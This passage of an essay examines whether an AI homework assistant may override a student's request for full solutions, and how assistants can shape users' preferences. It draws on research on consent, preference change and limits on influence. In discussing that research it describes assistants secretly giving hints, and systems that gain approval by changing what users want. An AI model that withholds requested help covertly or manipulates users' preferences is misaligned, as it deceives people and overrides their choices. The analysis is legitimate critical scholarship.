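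They concede that making a mode optional doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and screen design still steer people, and they want someone to audit these design choices. For example, a menu offering Leila "Grow" or "Just give me the answer" would leave her free to pick either, but she could also tell from the labels what the company thought of her.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, ask more directly who has the authority to decide. They want AI developers to aim at human flourishing as well as safety, but warn that this aim could become paternalistic without respect for different ideas of the good life. To avoid this, they distinguish consented guidance, in which a user authorises a system to bring her immediate actions into line with her own higher-order goals, from what they call technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines those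 goals or enforces them on her behalf. Some users may want an assistant that only follows instructions, and others must be able to choose one that supports their long-term development.

This is close to the consent account, and it sorts most of the cases easily. Leila's own study mode is guidance, and secret hints are an imposition. Schools are harder, because Laukkonen and colleagues want communities as well as individual users to keep the power to decide what a system should pursue, and a community can disagree with its members. If Leila's school or church chooses an assistant for her, the people who run it may have consented to the guidance, but it may still be an imposition on her. Spreading authority among many communities makes it less likely that one company's idea of a good life will determine how everyone gets help with homework. But someone who refuses hints still needs to know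 whether her refusal overrides her community's decision. It should if she is an adult using the assistant outside her coursework.

### When the assistant shapes what she will want

Someone who can't show that Leila agreed to the hints may still predict that she will be glad of them, and by June she may well be. After thirty evenings of working things out for herself, she could come to enjoy it and look down on people who ask for the answer. The assistant will then have helped to produce the approval that its makers cite in its defence, like the military school whose graduates think boys need military schools.

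Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people normally form and revise their preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, partly through the tools they use. Merely choosing something can lead a person to value it more, especially if her earlier preference was weak. An assistant that always gives full solutions isn't neutral either, because a user who gets them for a year may lose patience with anything slower. So a company can't avoid influencing its users' preferences by doing exactly what they ask.

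Carroll and colleagues had formally stated the problem in 2024. Standard methods for training AI through rewards assume that what counts as a good result stays fixed. As Kanwal and Tran explain, Carroll and colleagues instead made the person's preferences part of the situation that the AI's actions can change. Anyone judging the AI then has to decide which of the person's preferences to judge by, a choice that existing methods already make implicitly. Imitating what people do favours the preferences they had early on, while training on their ratings favours the ones they have after the interaction.

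Hypothetical scores show why the choice matters. Suppose full solutions would lead Leila to value convenience, and hints would lead her to value working unaided.

| Judged by | Full solutions | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| The preferences she starts with | 6 | 4 |
| The preferences full solutions would give her | 8 | 2 |
| The preferences hints would give her | 3 | 8 |

Full solutions are better by the preferences Leila starts with. But if we judge each policy by the preferences it produces, both score 8. Leila will be glad of whichever policy she gets, so the company can't use her gladness to choose between them. Harman's example of the deaf child raises the same problem. The problem is worse if the scores aren't tied, because a company that maximised eventual approval would choose whichever policy was better at making people approve of it.

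Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets an AI act only if the action is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person might have. If inaction means leaving Leila with the full solutions she asks for, hints fail, because she initially scores hints 4 and solutions 6. If it means not answering her at all, hints and solutions might both pass, and the rule wouldn't choose between them. Kanwal and Tran object that the rule is far too conservative, because inaction always passes.

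They propose to let AI systems influence people's preferences within limits. One limit, which they call reflective endorsement, requires that the person, judging by her final preferences, not be too dissatisfied with what happened. This alone would hardly restrain an assistant that could change those preferences, so they also limit influence. At each point in time, they compare the preferences the person is expected to have with the system to those she would have had under some baseline. Each gap must stay below a fixed size, and their sum must stay within a set total.

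How much the assistant influences Leila then depends almost entirely on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline might be a human tutor. A good tutor also holds back solutions and teaches students to like working alone, so the assistant hardly influences her by that standard, but the same hints influence her a great deal compared with an ordinary chatbot. A company that uses the tutor as its baseline assumes that Leila should be treated as someone who has a tutor. That assumption is reasonable if she or her school asked for one, but it is the point in dispute if nobody did.

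Two of their other proposals leave less room for interpretation. The first is that a system should not make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape what they want. Secret hints fail this test, since Leila falsely believes she is getting the best help available. Even an open tutor might fail it, because the Turkish students' overconfidence about their exam may be part of why they valued the hint tutor. Telling them their real results would easily correct this. The second is that a system should keep someone's options open when it is unsure what she wants or her preferences are unstable. That favours an override, because a user who can opt out any evening isn't committed to a guess about what she will want in June.

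Kanwal and Tran don't claim that these limits are uniquely correct, and nobody can yet measure a person's preferences well enough to enforce the limits precisely. The same difficulty affects Anderson and colleagues' proposal to follow up with users days or weeks later and, where the measures prove valid, train on the results. They hope this will reduce regret, among other things. An assistant could learn to reduce regret by giving better help or by making people less inclined to regret things.

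A simpler safeguard is to ask users what standard they would judge the assistant by before it starts to influence them. If Leila writes in September that she wants to pass the June exam without help, and she passes, the hints have met a standard she set before they could affect it. If all she can say in June is that struggling with statistics builds character, the company should find out whether anyone who got the full solutions agrees.
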